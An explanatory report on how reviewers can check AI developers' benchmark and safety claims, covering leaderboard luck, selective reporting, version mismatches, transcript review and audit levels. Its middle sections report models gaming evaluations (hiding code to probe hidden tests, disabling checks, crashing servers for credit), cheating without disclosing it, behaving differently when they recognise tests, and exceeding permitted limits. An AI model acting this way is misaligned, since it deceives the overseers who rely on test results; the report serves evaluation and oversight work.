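The two sides are closer than these figures suggest. According to the paper's appendix, a score based on 3,000 votes has a standard error of about 6.3 points. By the best-of-N formula, the best of 50 equally good versions would score about 14 points too high, which is not far from the organisers' 11. The same formula gives the expected effect of luck for 27 equally good versions:

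| Votes per version | Standard error of each score | Expected inflation of the best of 27 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11 points | 22 points |
| 2,000 | 8 points | 16 points |
| 3,000 | 6 points | 13 points |

The 50-point gain from trying 20 versions arises because the simulated versions differ in quality. Their observed scores would need a spread of about 27 points to produce a gain that large. If each version had 3,000 votes, only about 3 of the 50 points would be luck. The other 47 would arise because the site's voters really do prefer the chosen version, which the developer found by trying enough of them.

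LMArena considers this a benefit because a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. The argument is sound if the developer releases the version that earned the score and voters' preferences match what customers want, but both conditions can fail. In a post on his software blog, *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, Willison (2025) noted that the high-scoring Llama 4 model was not the one Meta released. He also noted that voters tend to like bulleted lists and answers of a certain length, which may have little to do with a model's underlying quality.

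Private testing can also help a developer train its next model, because the site shares users' conversations with the companies whose models took part. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received around 20% of all the site's data. To measure the value of such data, they trained three copies of a small Cohere model on different mixtures and tested them on 500 prompts of the kind that the site's users write. The copy trained without the site's data beat a rival model 23.5% of the time, compared with 49.9% for the copy whose training mixture was 70% site data. The 70% copy did slightly worse than the first on a general-knowledge test, so the improvement seems specific to this style of prompt.

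The organisers objected that an AI model had judged these answers, and that the result was therefore weak evidence about a leaderboard based on human votes. This limits what the 49.9% can show about the leaderboard, but the experiment is still evidence that a developer can raise its score on one kind of test without making the model better in general.

Both sides had an interest in the outcome. Cohere competes with the companies that the paper criticises, and the researchers disclosed that they began the study after noticing how rarely the site showed one of Cohere's models. The organisers were defending their leaderboard's reputation. They replied that any developer could test as many models as the site had room for, that they had published this policy in March 2024, and that they had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since the start of 2025. The researchers found no private models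 from academic laboratories and suspected that only some developers knew they could submit several models at once.

### What the organisers changed

LMArena responded to part of the criticism by promising to mark a model's score as provisional if its developer had tested more than 10 versions in parallel. The label would stay until the released model had collected 2,000 new votes.

New votes remove the effect of luck, as fresh questions would on an ordinary test. Suppose the score of the top-scoring of 27 equally good versions is inflated by 16 points after 2,000 votes. If the site keeps the old votes and adds 2,000 new ones, the expected inflation falls to about 8 points. After 18,000 new votes, it is below 2. The score is least reliable in the first days after a release, which is also when the developer's announcement gets the most attention.

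The rules now go further in some respects. Under the renamed site's policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, any score that includes votes from before a model's public release stays preliminary until enough new votes arrive. A developer that wants a model on the leaderboard before its public release must confirm in writing that it will release the same model. If the released model turns out to be different, which was the problem with Llama 4, the site removes the entry until it can test the model again.

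Developers can still test several private versions, receive the results confidentially and withdraw a version during testing. The policy does not require anyone to publish the number of versions or their scores. Singh and colleagues had asked for both, along with a limit on private versions and a ban on withdrawing scores. Willison wanted a note beside each top entry with the number of versions the developer had tried and the others' scores. He argued that this would help readers distinguish a lucky or specially tuned winner from a family of models that all did well. The label for preliminary scores addresses luck but does not help readers make that distinction.

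### Choosing which benchmarks to advertise

Developers have even more freedom in choosing which benchmarks to put in an announcement. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) collected every benchmark mentioned in the main announcements of 139 models that 11 developers released in 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks, 146 (63%) appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 89 were mentioned for only one model.

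Few benchmarks appear in enough announcements to allow a broad comparison between developers. The most popular, the mathematics competition AIME 2025, appeared in 47% of the announcements the study analysed, and the fifteenth most popular appeared in only 16%. GPQA Diamond, which Epoch reran, ranked second overall and first among Western developers, so it is one of the few benchmarks on which customers can easily compare companies. If only one developer advertises a benchmark, readers usually have nothing to compare the score with, even if it is accurate.

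Developers also described the same benchmark in different ways. LiveCodeBench is a programming test, but only 54% of the announcements that included it presented it as one. Others used it as evidence of reasoning or of skill at carrying out tasks independently. Companies created some of the benchmarks themselves, and OpenAI highlighted 10 of its own.

Known errors in a benchmark did not seem to stop developers from citing it. In July 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse reported that published research directly contradicted the answers to about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. More than 60% of the announcements that mentioned the test came out after that report.

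Baack and colleagues argue that developers use benchmarks largely to tell a flattering story about progress. Their data are consistent with this explanation but cannot prove it, because they do not include the scores that developers left out. Some of the variety in the benchmarks developers report arises because the models do different jobs, and because 28% of the benchmarks were published in 2025 itself, which left little time to adopt them. The study also excluded model cards, which are longer than announcements and may include results that the announcements omit. The study shows that developers have a lot of room to disclose results selectively, but it does not measure how much they do so.

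### Accurate scores, flattering choices

Meta's published GPQA score for Llama 4 Maverick was 2.8 points above Epoch's, the largest positive difference in the table but still within one standard error. On Chatbot Arena, Meta had tested 27 private models, and the version on the leaderboard was not the one it released. An auditor who only reran the published benchmarks would have found little wrong with the release.

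The other large gaps also came mainly from choices about what to measure and report. OpenAI's headline result for o3 came from an unreleased version run with generous computation. Epic's figures depended on how the company defined sepsis. Some reported numbers are false, such as the HealthBench scores from a misconfigured test that OpenAI corrected, but in these checks false numbers explain less of the inflation than the choice of version, test conditions and benchmark.

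This conclusion is firmest for well-known tests of released models, because outsiders can rerun them. A false score on a private test could go unnoticed for years. All of these checks also concerned how well a system performs, so they don't show how often developers understate dangerous capabilities or misbehaviour. Outsiders can repeat far fewer of the tests for those.

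## Why can a complete test history still mislead?

A developer could hand over every test run it ever made, and the record might still not support the claim that a system is safe. The tests must also be valid, meaning that their results bear on that claim. Suppose a company claims that its model cannot break into computer networks and cites 500 runs in which the model failed to do so. If the hacking tools were broken in all 500 runs, the record is accurate and complete but provides no evidence about the model's ability.

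A reviewer who suspects that some runs were omitted can estimate the resulting bias from the number of runs and the noise in the test. No similar formula exists for the error in an invalid test, which measures the wrong thing, and running it more times only makes that measurement more precise.

### Testing an earlier version

OpenAI's o1, the model behind the controversy that CNBC reported in May 2025, shows how a difference between versions can matter. The first PDF of OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) described the test results as covering the whole o1 family and warned that the released model's scores might differ slightly. The card's web version (OpenAI, 2024) named two checkpoints. OpenAI had run its tests for forbidden content and similar problems on the version it released on December 5, but it had used a near-final version for outside red-teaming and for its preparedness tests, which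 measure dangerous capabilities and help determine whether OpenAI may release a model under its own rules.

OpenAI argued that the earlier test results still applied because both versions shared the same base model and the later one differed only in following instructions and formats better.

But the hacking results in the same card weaken that defence. OpenAI gave the near-final o1 competition exercises that require the model to break into a deliberately vulnerable system and find a hidden string. It solved 46% of the high-school exercises, 13% of the college ones and 13% of the professional ones. The older o1-preview had solved 50%, 25% and 16%. OpenAI attributed most of the gap to o1-preview's better instruction-following, which it went on to improve in o1, among other skills, before release. *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, by the blogger Zvi, quotes an OpenAI employee who confirmed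 that the tested checkpoint was worse at following instructions and said the released o1 was better than o1-preview in every meaningful way.

The mismatch probably did not change the outcome. OpenAI had rated o1-preview "Low" for cyber risk despite its higher scores, so the released o1 could have matched those scores and kept the same rating. For a model just below a threshold, a similar improvement could have raised the rating.

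OpenAI was more specific in the *o3-mini System Card*, which covers its next small model. According to the card, red-teaming and two persuasion tests with human participants used a near-final checkpoint, and all other tests used the launched model. Tests with people are slow to repeat, so developers may not be able to avoid every mismatch between the tested and released versions. If they state which version produced each result, reviewers can at least decide which results to discount.

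### Low scores from weak elicitation

Weak elicitation, where testers do too little to bring out a capability, had a large effect on some results in the o1 card. METR, a research nonprofit that assesses whether AI systems could cause catastrophes, tested an earlier checkpoint of o1 on long computer tasks. In a simple test setup, o1 seemed weaker than a model already on the market. After METR adapted the setup slightly, partly by having o1 choose among six options at each step, o1 did about as well as people given two hours per attempt.

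Even in the better setup, METR estimated that around 70% of o1's failures were probably spurious, for example because the model used its tools incorrectly. METR didn't know which tool formats OpenAI had used in training. If a model fails 60 of 100 tasks and 70% of those failures are spurious, 42 of the results don't measure its ability, and its success rate in a sound setup could be anywhere from 40% to 82%.

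OpenAI's biological tests for the o1 card produced an even larger difference. One task was to order synthetic DNA online. The smaller model o1-mini succeeded in 0% of attempts with one harness and 100% with another, which the testing company Ranger had built to control a web browser. OpenAI published both figures. A reviewer who had seen only the first would have concluded that the model could not do the task.

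Reviewers can look for such problems in the transcripts, the step-by-step records of what a model did in each run. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) analysed 6,390 transcripts for *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* and found refusals and faults in tool use. Both can lower a score without revealing anything about the model's limits.

A reviewer can't interpret a low score without knowing how many attempts the model had. OpenAI gave o1 12 attempts at each hacking exercise, with up to 60 rounds of tool use per attempt. A model with a 1% chance of success per attempt has an 11% chance of solving an exercise within 12 attempts and a 63% chance within 100. A failure after 12 attempts is therefore weak evidence about what a patient attacker could achieve.

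The reviewer also needs to know which tools were available, and even testers can be mistaken about this. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had been running the programming test SWE-bench Verified with internet access, while other evaluators ran it without. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* explains that the benchmark's documentation did not clearly specify the setting, so the agency learned of the difference by reading transcripts that the other evaluators had posted.

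Tests with and without safeguards measure different things. UK AISI runs cyber tests with open internet access and some safety filters disabled, according to its *Incident Report*. The results indicate what someone could do after getting past the safeguards. A reviewer needs results with the safeguards on to learn what an ordinary user can get from the product.

### Three answers from the same runs

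A scoring rule can change a result even when everyone agrees on what happened in each run. METR's main measure of capability is the time horizon, which is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, METR estimates this from the model's successes and failures on more than 100 programming tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

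In June 2026, METR (2026) applied this method to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about tests it was not supposed to see. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained details of the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted runs in which Sol cheated.

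| Treatment of runs with cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The standard rule gives a model no credit for a task on which it cheated, even if it could have solved the task honestly. This can understate the model's ability. In a correction to the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported that the model had answered 11 questions in a web-research test in unintended ways. When Anthropic removed the leaked information and reran those questions, the model still answered eight correctly, and its score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Marking all 11 answers wrong would have lowered the score by almost 0.9 points.

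Excluding the runs with cheating works if the remaining tasks are a fair sample. They were not in METR's test, because Sol had cheated on several of the long tasks that were most informative about its limits. METR had no usable data for those tasks, and the top of the interval equals more than five years of full-time work.

If cheating counts as success, a model that finds the answer gets the same score as one that solves the problem. This may be reasonable for measuring how much trouble a model could cause, since the ability to exploit a test environment is useful to an attacker, but it is a poor way to measure programming skill.

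METR considered none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that Sol was not significantly more capable in software and research than other leading models, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. A reviewer who saw only the standard figure would have found Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and might not have realised how little the test had established.

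### What the logs contain

METR could compare three scoring rules because it had detected the cheating. If testers miss cheating, the false successes stay in the score. In November 2025, Hamin and Edelman of CAISI reported on a search of the agency's old evaluation logs. They distinguished models that found the solution somewhere they should not have looked from models that satisfied the automatic grader without doing the intended task.

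Reading every log by hand would have taken too long, so CAISI had several AI models read each transcript, as *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* explains. The models also received a list of known tricks, the original score and information about the intended solution. Each model rated its confidence from 1 to 10 that cheating had occurred. CAISI reported cases with an average rating of at least 5, and people checked every instance of successful cheating.

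On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises, models succeeded by finding answers or walkthroughs online in 0.3% of logs. On SWE-bench Verified, they copied from newer versions of the software in 0.1% of logs, and in 0.2% they passed by disabling checks in the code or adding special cases for the tests. The rate was highest, at 4.8%, on CVE-Bench, where a model must attack a server through a specific known flaw. Several models simply overwhelmed the server with data until it stopped responding, and the grader counted this as success.

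These percentages appear to be shares of all logs, including failed runs, so the shares of successful solutions would be higher. Five models each attempted 498 programming tasks, and the review found that five of the 2,490 runs (0.2%) succeeded by disabling checks or adding special cases. All five were by o4-mini and raised its score by one percentage point, which is enough to change the order of two closely matched models.

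CAISI describes the rates as lower bounds because its tool may have missed some cases. Unsuccessful attempts were much more common. All 14 models in one Cybench analysis tried to guess the hidden string on at least one exercise, but none ever guessed correctly.

More recent models still try to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives AISI's rates for five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, ranging from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. These figures include failed attempts, so they do not show that cheating has become more common since CAISI's review. AISI says it manually reviews transcripts before publishing any capability result and that, as far as it knows, no successful cheating remains in its published results.

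Asking a model whether it cheated is a poor substitute for reading the logs. In UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, models described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time. They also often cheated without mentioning it in their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes as it works.

### When a model recognises the test

A model may behave better when it detects that it is being tested. Researchers call the ability to detect tests evaluation awareness. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) notes that leading models can often recognise evaluations, and introduces a benchmark to measure how well models do this and how easy each evaluation is to detect.

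Researchers find more signs that a model recognizes a test when they look beyond what it writes. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) reports that Anthropic found Claude Mythos Preview mentioned being tested in 0.8% of cases, but found unspoken signs of recognition in its internal activity in 6.5%. A reviewer who had only the written reasoning would have missed most of these. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models had. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess whether a leading model was misaligned (inclined to act against its developer's intentions) because the model had mentioned the possibility of a test so often that the evaluator considered its results unreliable.

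A model's recognition that it is being tested weakens a clean result only if it changes what the model does, and the evidence on this is mixed. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, worked with OpenAI on an experiment that edited o3's written reasoning. When the researchers removed passages about being tested, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, it fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Apollo has an interest in the question because it uses these results to argue that evaluators like itself should have deeper access to models, but the experiment directly tests whether the reasoning affects behaviour.

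Anthropic found smaller effects in its own models. When it suppressed Claude Opus 4.6's internal signals associated with recognising a test, the model became somewhat more willing to cooperate with misuse, but most other results changed little. Zvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's alternative explanation that wondering whether it is being tested may be part of how the model spots misuse, in which case it would also wonder this with real users. He thought this should be easy to check. Anthropic again reported only modest effects on behaviour for Opus 4.8.

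*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues, who found that a reasoning model's statement that it is being tested has little effect on its behaviour. This is reassuring about cases where models say they recognise a test, but the Mythos figures suggest that models often recognise one without saying so.

As explained earlier, 300 trials without a failure are good evidence that a system fails less than 1% of the time. But if a model misbehaves 1.8 times as often when it is not thinking about a test, as o3 roughly did, the same result only supports a failure rate below about 1.8% in real use. If a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, and it recognises nine tests in ten, only 30 of the 300 trials are informative, and they rule out only failure rates above roughly 10%.

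The published experiments look more like the first case. They cannot rule out the second for future models, because a model that recognised every test and behaved well in all of them would produce the same results as a safe one.

### Training towards the test

Developers use test failures to improve their models, and the next version usually does better on the same tests. A reviewer wants to know whether it will also do better in situations nobody has tested. Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outsiders find this hard to judge. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, which test whether a model behaves as intended, but their training may have taught the models only to do well on those benchmarks.

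A result for GPT-6 Astra illustrates the difficulty. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, OpenAI built a new test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether the model goes beyond what it is allowed to do. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its limits in 48% of cases and Astra in 0%. The Sol figure is for a version without production safeguards, and OpenAI does not state in the comparison whether Astra had them.

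Astra may have learned to respect limits generally, or only in situations that resemble the Hugging Face incident. Six days after releasing its system card, OpenAI revised the alignment section to clarify which tests it had built after training. Such tests are better evidence because training cannot have targeted them directly, although the same incident may have influenced both the training and the test. OpenAI also added that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

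*OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, argues that OpenAI fixed known failures one at a time without solving the underlying problem. It cites simulated tests by AISI in which Astra took malicious actions up to 12% of the time when its instructions left unclear whether internet access was allowed. These results show that the 0% result does not extend to every setting. They are weaker evidence for the post's explanation, because a model with real but incomplete improvements could also do well when the limits are clear and worse when they are ambiguous.

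METR's report on Sol gives another reason to be careful with sudden improvements. Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly, and OpenAI detected this and shared the incidents with METR. METR found that reassuring, because a company that catches such behaviour would probably also catch something worse. METR said it could become more concerned if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. It considers it impossible to check whether they had in an ordinary pre-release test, because that would require deep access to the company's internal systems.

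A developer can reduce the problem by testing on material that the model cannot have seen in training. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that after Astra scored 100% on a public test of exploiting software flaws, OpenAI built a new internal version of the test because it worried that the model might have seen the material before. This is easier for capabilities than for alignment, where a new test may still be similar enough to old ones for a model to recognise it.

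Cotra concludes that most of companies' existing claims are too vague to verify or disprove, so checking them is not the most urgent task. She would rather companies and outside investigators produce much more evidence about how models behave and publish as much of it as possible.

### Perfect scores on self-written tests

*Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (Guo, Cao and colleagues, 2026) shows how far scores can drift from real performance when the same system writes both the product and its tests. The researchers asked seven AI models to write programs that play five Atari video games. Over ten rounds, each model revised its program and the tests it used to judge the program. The researchers also measured each program with a hidden evaluation under slightly different conditions, such as a game that sometimes repeated the previous move.

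In all 35 combinations of model and game, the final program scored at least 0.70 out of 1 on tests the model had written itself. In the hidden evaluation, 15 of the 35 programs did worse than random play, which a complete record of the models' own tests would not have shown. GPT-5.5's programs got perfect scores on its own tests for all five games, but in the hidden evaluation its Pong program got the lowest possible score and its Seaquest program got zero.

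A model that misunderstands a game will write tests based on the same misunderstanding, so its program can pass them all even if the model does not cheat. Forbidding the models to weaken their tests did not reliably help. In the game Breakout, four of six models got lower hidden scores under that rule than with no rule.

The researchers then added a check hidden from the models. It compared each new program with the previous one under conditions the researchers had chosen, and rejected clear declines. All six models did better at Breakout with this check than without protection. When four models were compared using the same number of proposed programs, the average score rose from 7.7 to 15.4. A check that used only the models' own tests, but restored the previous version after a rejection, reached 13.9, so most of the gain in that comparison may have come from keeping older programs that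 worked.

A developer that designs both a model and its safety tests can make the same mistake in both, although a company has many people who can notice a bad test, and programs for Atari games differ greatly from a commercial AI system. The experiment suggests that developers should also be careful with the results of outside checks. Five of the six models did worse at Breakout when they saw their numerical scores on the hidden check than when they learned only whether each program had passed, and the sixth did equally well. The size of the effect is uncertain because there were three runs per condition and scores varied widely, but the pattern is what one would expect if the models had started to tailor their programs to the check.

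## How can a reviewer separate verified results from unverified ones?

System cards mix results that outsiders have checked with results that rest on the developer's word, often in the same table. To separate them, a reviewer can take one result at a time, write out the claim it is meant to support, record how the developer produced it, and grade how much of it an outsider has confirmed. This is slow, so it makes sense to start with the results on which the release decision depends.

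### Start from the claim

A result can be accurate and still fail to support the claim that accompanies it. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) shows how this happens with self-driving cars. Companies that tested automated cars on California's public roads had to report their mileage and their disengagements, the times a car left automated mode. Disengagements per mile are an unreliable way to rank the companies, because a company that tests on quiet streets will probably report few even if its software is poor, and because the reports left out simulations, private roads and some driving in other states.

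Crash reports to the US federal government do not relate crashes to the distance driven, so a company whose cars drive ten times as far may report more crashes even if its cars are safer. A study of 7.14 million miles driven by Waymo's cars without a human driver accounted for distance and compared the crashes with human benchmarks. As Lin and colleagues point out, that comparison still depends on matching the roads and driving conditions.

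A reviewer can write the claim as a full sentence that names the version, the behaviour, the conditions of use and the comparison. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), Anthropic's launch page for the model, describes it as much less likely than recent models to take actions that are hard to reverse. A reviewer might expand this to "The version customers receive, working on their own files, takes such actions less often than Opus 5 does." Anthropic makes the statement while describing simulated scenarios. Results from those scenarios support the expanded claim only if the model behaves the same way in real work, which the simulation scores cannot show.

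### What to record

For each result, the reviewer records the model version, date, test setup, number of attempts, who ran the test, who scored it, what logs exist and who has seen them. Earlier cases such as OpenAI's FrontierMath score for o3 and CAISI's programming tests with internet access show why the version, date and setup need separate entries.

The people who ran a test and the people who scored it also need separate entries. Anthropic ran the RNA test and Dyno Therapeutics scored it, but an entry such as "tested with an outside partner" wouldn't show who did which.

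METR's measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol is an example of a nearly full record. OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint and a second, "railfree" version, and METR published its summary in June 2026. METR ran its own software tasks in its own harness and had access to the model's raw chain of thought. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the text. A reviewer can tell from these facts that an outsider tested the right version and that the developer had some control over what the outsider could publish.

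Reviewers should leave unknown entries blank rather than fill in the most likely answer. They can then ask the developer, which already has most of the answers, about each blank. A blank limits how highly the reviewer can grade the result, but it is not a sign of misconduct, since developers leave many details out of system cards to save space.

### A ladder of confirmation

The grades form a ladder from a bare statement to a test that an outsider designed and ran.

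| Grade | What it rules out | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Bare statement | Very little, although the company can no longer deny making the claim | Almost everything |
| Described method | An obvious mismatch between the test and the claim | The company may not have followed the method, or may have made mistakes |
| Logs shared | A score with no runs behind it, unless the company forged the logs | Nobody may have read the logs, and the company may have chosen which to share |
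| Logs rescored by an outsider | Scoring errors and visible cheating in those runs | Missing runs, the wrong model version, a poor test |
| Test rerun by an outsider on the version to be released | A version mismatch, and a score that depended heavily on luck | Faults in the test, or questions that the model saw in training |
| Test designed and run by an outsider | A test that the developer chose to suit its model | The outsider's own mistakes, weak elicitation, a model that recognises the test |

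A reviewer can treat a result as fully verified if its logs have been rescored and they identify the model version and record each step. If an outsider has confirmed only part of a result, such as the scores in the RNA test, the reviewer should grade each part separately.

A higher grade of verification does not always make a lower one unnecessary. For example, an outsider who reran CVE-Bench with the same automatic grader would probably have reproduced the false successes that CAISI found in its logs and taken them as confirmation. A reviewer should ask for both a rerun and a reading of the logs when a result could change the decision.

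The tested version also has to match the released one when an outsider does the testing. In November 2026, the blogger thezvi reported in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Anthropic had given METR an early version of Mythos 5.2 that was stronger at AI research than the released one. This mismatch made the test more cautious, because METR examined the more capable model.

Even a test at the top of the ladder can be inconclusive. METR, an outside evaluator, tested the right version of Sol on its own tasks but could not produce a robust estimate because of the cheating. By November, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) had described the problem more generally in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reporting that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The ladder only shows who has confirmed a result, so the reviewer still has to judge whether the test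 was sound.

Press coverage that only repeats a developer's result does not verify it, however many articles appear. Business Today's *Anthropic introduces Claude Opus 5.5, its new lower cost AI model* relayed the model's score of 66.4% on the benchmark Terminal-Bench 4.0, compared with 57.9% for GPT-6 Astra. The article called the 8.5-percentage-point gap "8.5% higher efficiency", which is a different quantity, and at one point attributed Anthropic's blog post to OpenAI.

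### Sorting the claims for Claude Opus 5.5

The executive summary of Anthropic's system card for Opus 5.5 contains most of the claims a reviewer would want to sort. The table shows grades for five of them and for the Terminal-Bench score.

| Claim | Who tested it | Grade from the summary and launch material |
|---|---|---|
| It lacks the ability to help make novel chemical or biological weapons (the CB-2 threshold) | Anthropic | Described method |
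| It is far from replacing Anthropic's researchers | Anthropic; METR ran related tests | Partly an outsider's own test |
| AI has not produced a sustained doubling of Anthropic's pace of development | Anthropic, from internal measures; METR examined a related question | Described method, with some outside evidence |
| It has the best score of any model on Anthropic's alignment audit | Anthropic | Described method |
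| Anthropic found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, a way around its safeguards | Anthropic | Bare statement |
| It scores 66.4% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Anthropic published the score | Described method, which outsiders could raise by rerunning the test |

The body of the card may justify a higher grade for some of these, and a reviewer would look there next.

The claims about AI research have the most outside evidence. METR (2026) had access to Opus 5.5 for ten business days before release and tested it on five tasks, including a limited version of a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR wanted to find out whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically accelerate research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. METR was not paid, and Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR signed off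 on it.

According to Anthropic's card, external testing produced findings "consistent with" the company's determination about AI research. This wording is accurate, but a hurried reader could take it to mean that METR confirmed the determination. METR said it did not intend its work to verify compliance with any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies. The threshold in question involves a doubling in the pace of development, and the evidence on it includes internal measures that five tasks cannot reproduce.

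A later estimate suggests that this question is hard to settle. According to thezvi, METR reported in November that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. The estimate was for a later internal model, so it does not contradict the September claim. But the range includes 2, and thezvi objected when Anthropic then decided that Mythos 5.2 did not reach the relevant threshold.

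The alignment claim's position on the launch page might make it seem much better supported than it is. Anthropic writes there that external evaluators, including METR and a company called Frontier Design, tested the model before release. The next sentence reports the model's record result on the automated behavioural audit. That audit is Anthropic's own. It covers roughly 2,000 scenarios, according to Franzen's *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (2026). METR explicitly did not assess the model's alignment. Both sentences on the launch page are true, but a reviewer has to grade them separately.

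Anthropic bases its conclusion about Opus 5.5 and weapons partly on a comparison with Claude Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from that model and shared several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in it. This is a reasonable way to avoid repeating expensive tests, but the conclusion can be no firmer than the one about Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had reached with some uncertainty three weeks earlier. A reviewer therefore also needs the record for Mythos 5.1 before grading the claim about Opus 5.5.

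Two other claims in the summary contain the words "we report". The first is that Opus 5.5 does at least as well as Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 on all the cyber evaluations that Anthropic reports in the card. The second is that it does at least as well as Opus 5 on every reported test of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. An outsider could rerun all of these tests and confirm both claims without learning how the model did on any others. A reviewer should therefore copy Anthropic's careful wording into the record instead of shortening it to "better on all cyber tests".

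Anthropic's statement that it found no critical-severity jailbreak is stronger evidence if it searched thoroughly. Two people trying for a week and hundreds trying for several months could both find none. The reviewer should record the number of testers, the time they spent and their methods, because without these details the statement is weak evidence.

Some unverified results are unfavorable to the developer. Anthropic also reports that, without production safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models Anthropic evaluated as coding and computer-use agents. Like the audit score, this figure is supported only by Anthropic's own report, so it has the same level of verification.

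### Rerunning a sample

No auditor has time to rerun everything, but a random sample can reveal a good deal about the rest. Suppose a developer reports 60 results, of which six are overstated, and an auditor reruns ten chosen at random. The first overstated result has a 50 in 60 chance of falling among the 50 that the auditor skips. If it does, the second has a 49 in 59 chance, and so on. The probability that all six escape is

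(50 × 49 × 48 × 47 × 46 × 45) / (60 × 59 × 58 × 57 × 56 × 55) ≈ 0.32

The auditor therefore has a 68% chance of finding at least one overstated result. Twenty reruns would raise the chance to 92%, and it would take 23 to reach 95%. Five reruns, matching the number of tasks METR used for Opus 5.5, would give a 42% chance.

If an auditor reruns ten of the 60 results at random and all ten match the reported scores, the auditor can be fairly sure that overstated results are not widespread. If 15 of the 60 were overstated, the chance of missing them all would be only 4%. But a single overstated result would be missed five times out of six, and the release decision may depend on that one. To reduce this risk, auditors can always rerun the few results that matter most and sample the others at random.

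This arithmetic holds only if a rerun always exposes an overstated score, which is too optimistic for a noisy test. If a rerun exposes one only half the time, the probability of catching at least one with ten reruns falls from 68% to 41%.

The auditor can learn more by looking at the reruns together than by judging each one separately. In the earlier 200-question example, the best of ten runs scored 75% although the true pass rate was 70%. A single new run could easily score anywhere from 67% to 73%, so a drop on one test would prove little. But if the developer reported the best of ten runs on every test, rerunning ten such tests on fresh questions would give scores about five points lower on average. If the tests are similar and their errors independent, the standard error of that average drop would be about 1.2 points, so a five-point drop would be very unlikely to occur by chance.

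The auditor must choose which results to rerun, and should do so after the developer has committed to the full list of scores. A developer that knows in advance which results will be rerun can take special care with them.

Rerunning the reported tests cannot show a reviewer whether the developer left any out. Suppose a developer ran 100 tests, reported 60 accurately, and withheld the 40 with the worst results. A reviewer could rerun all 60 and find no error. To find the other 40, the reviewer would need other evidence, such as an independent list of the tests the developer ran.

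### Four levels of assurance

Reviewers who cannot verify results themselves may receive an auditor's conclusion instead, and they need to know how much the auditor checked. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to show this. Auditors at higher levels get more access and take less on trust.

A level 1 audit is time-limited and mainly concerns the properties of a particular system. The auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. Brundage and colleagues describe level 1 as the peak of current practice and recommend it as the minimum for all developers of leading models.

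At level 2, auditors see more non-public information and examine the company as a whole, including how it makes safety decisions. They also rerun a sample of its internal tests, which should help them catch cherry-picking. If they draw the sample from the company's internal list of tests, they may find poor results that aren't in the system card, but if they draw it only from the card, they face the limit described above. The paper recommends level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

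Auditors at level 3 would make still fewer assumptions. Level 4 would involve continuous verification that could rule out significant deception by the company, including deliberate selective disclosure. Brundage and colleagues consider neither level feasible yet. They ask governments, philanthropists and AI companies to fund research that would make both technically possible and cost-effective.

Depending on the audit level, auditors could have access to a model's inner workings, its training process, records of how the company allocates computing power, and interviews with staff. The paper suggests showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, at the company's offices and under a strict confidentiality agreement. A level 1 audit needs less access, which makes it easier to arrange but limits what it can establish.

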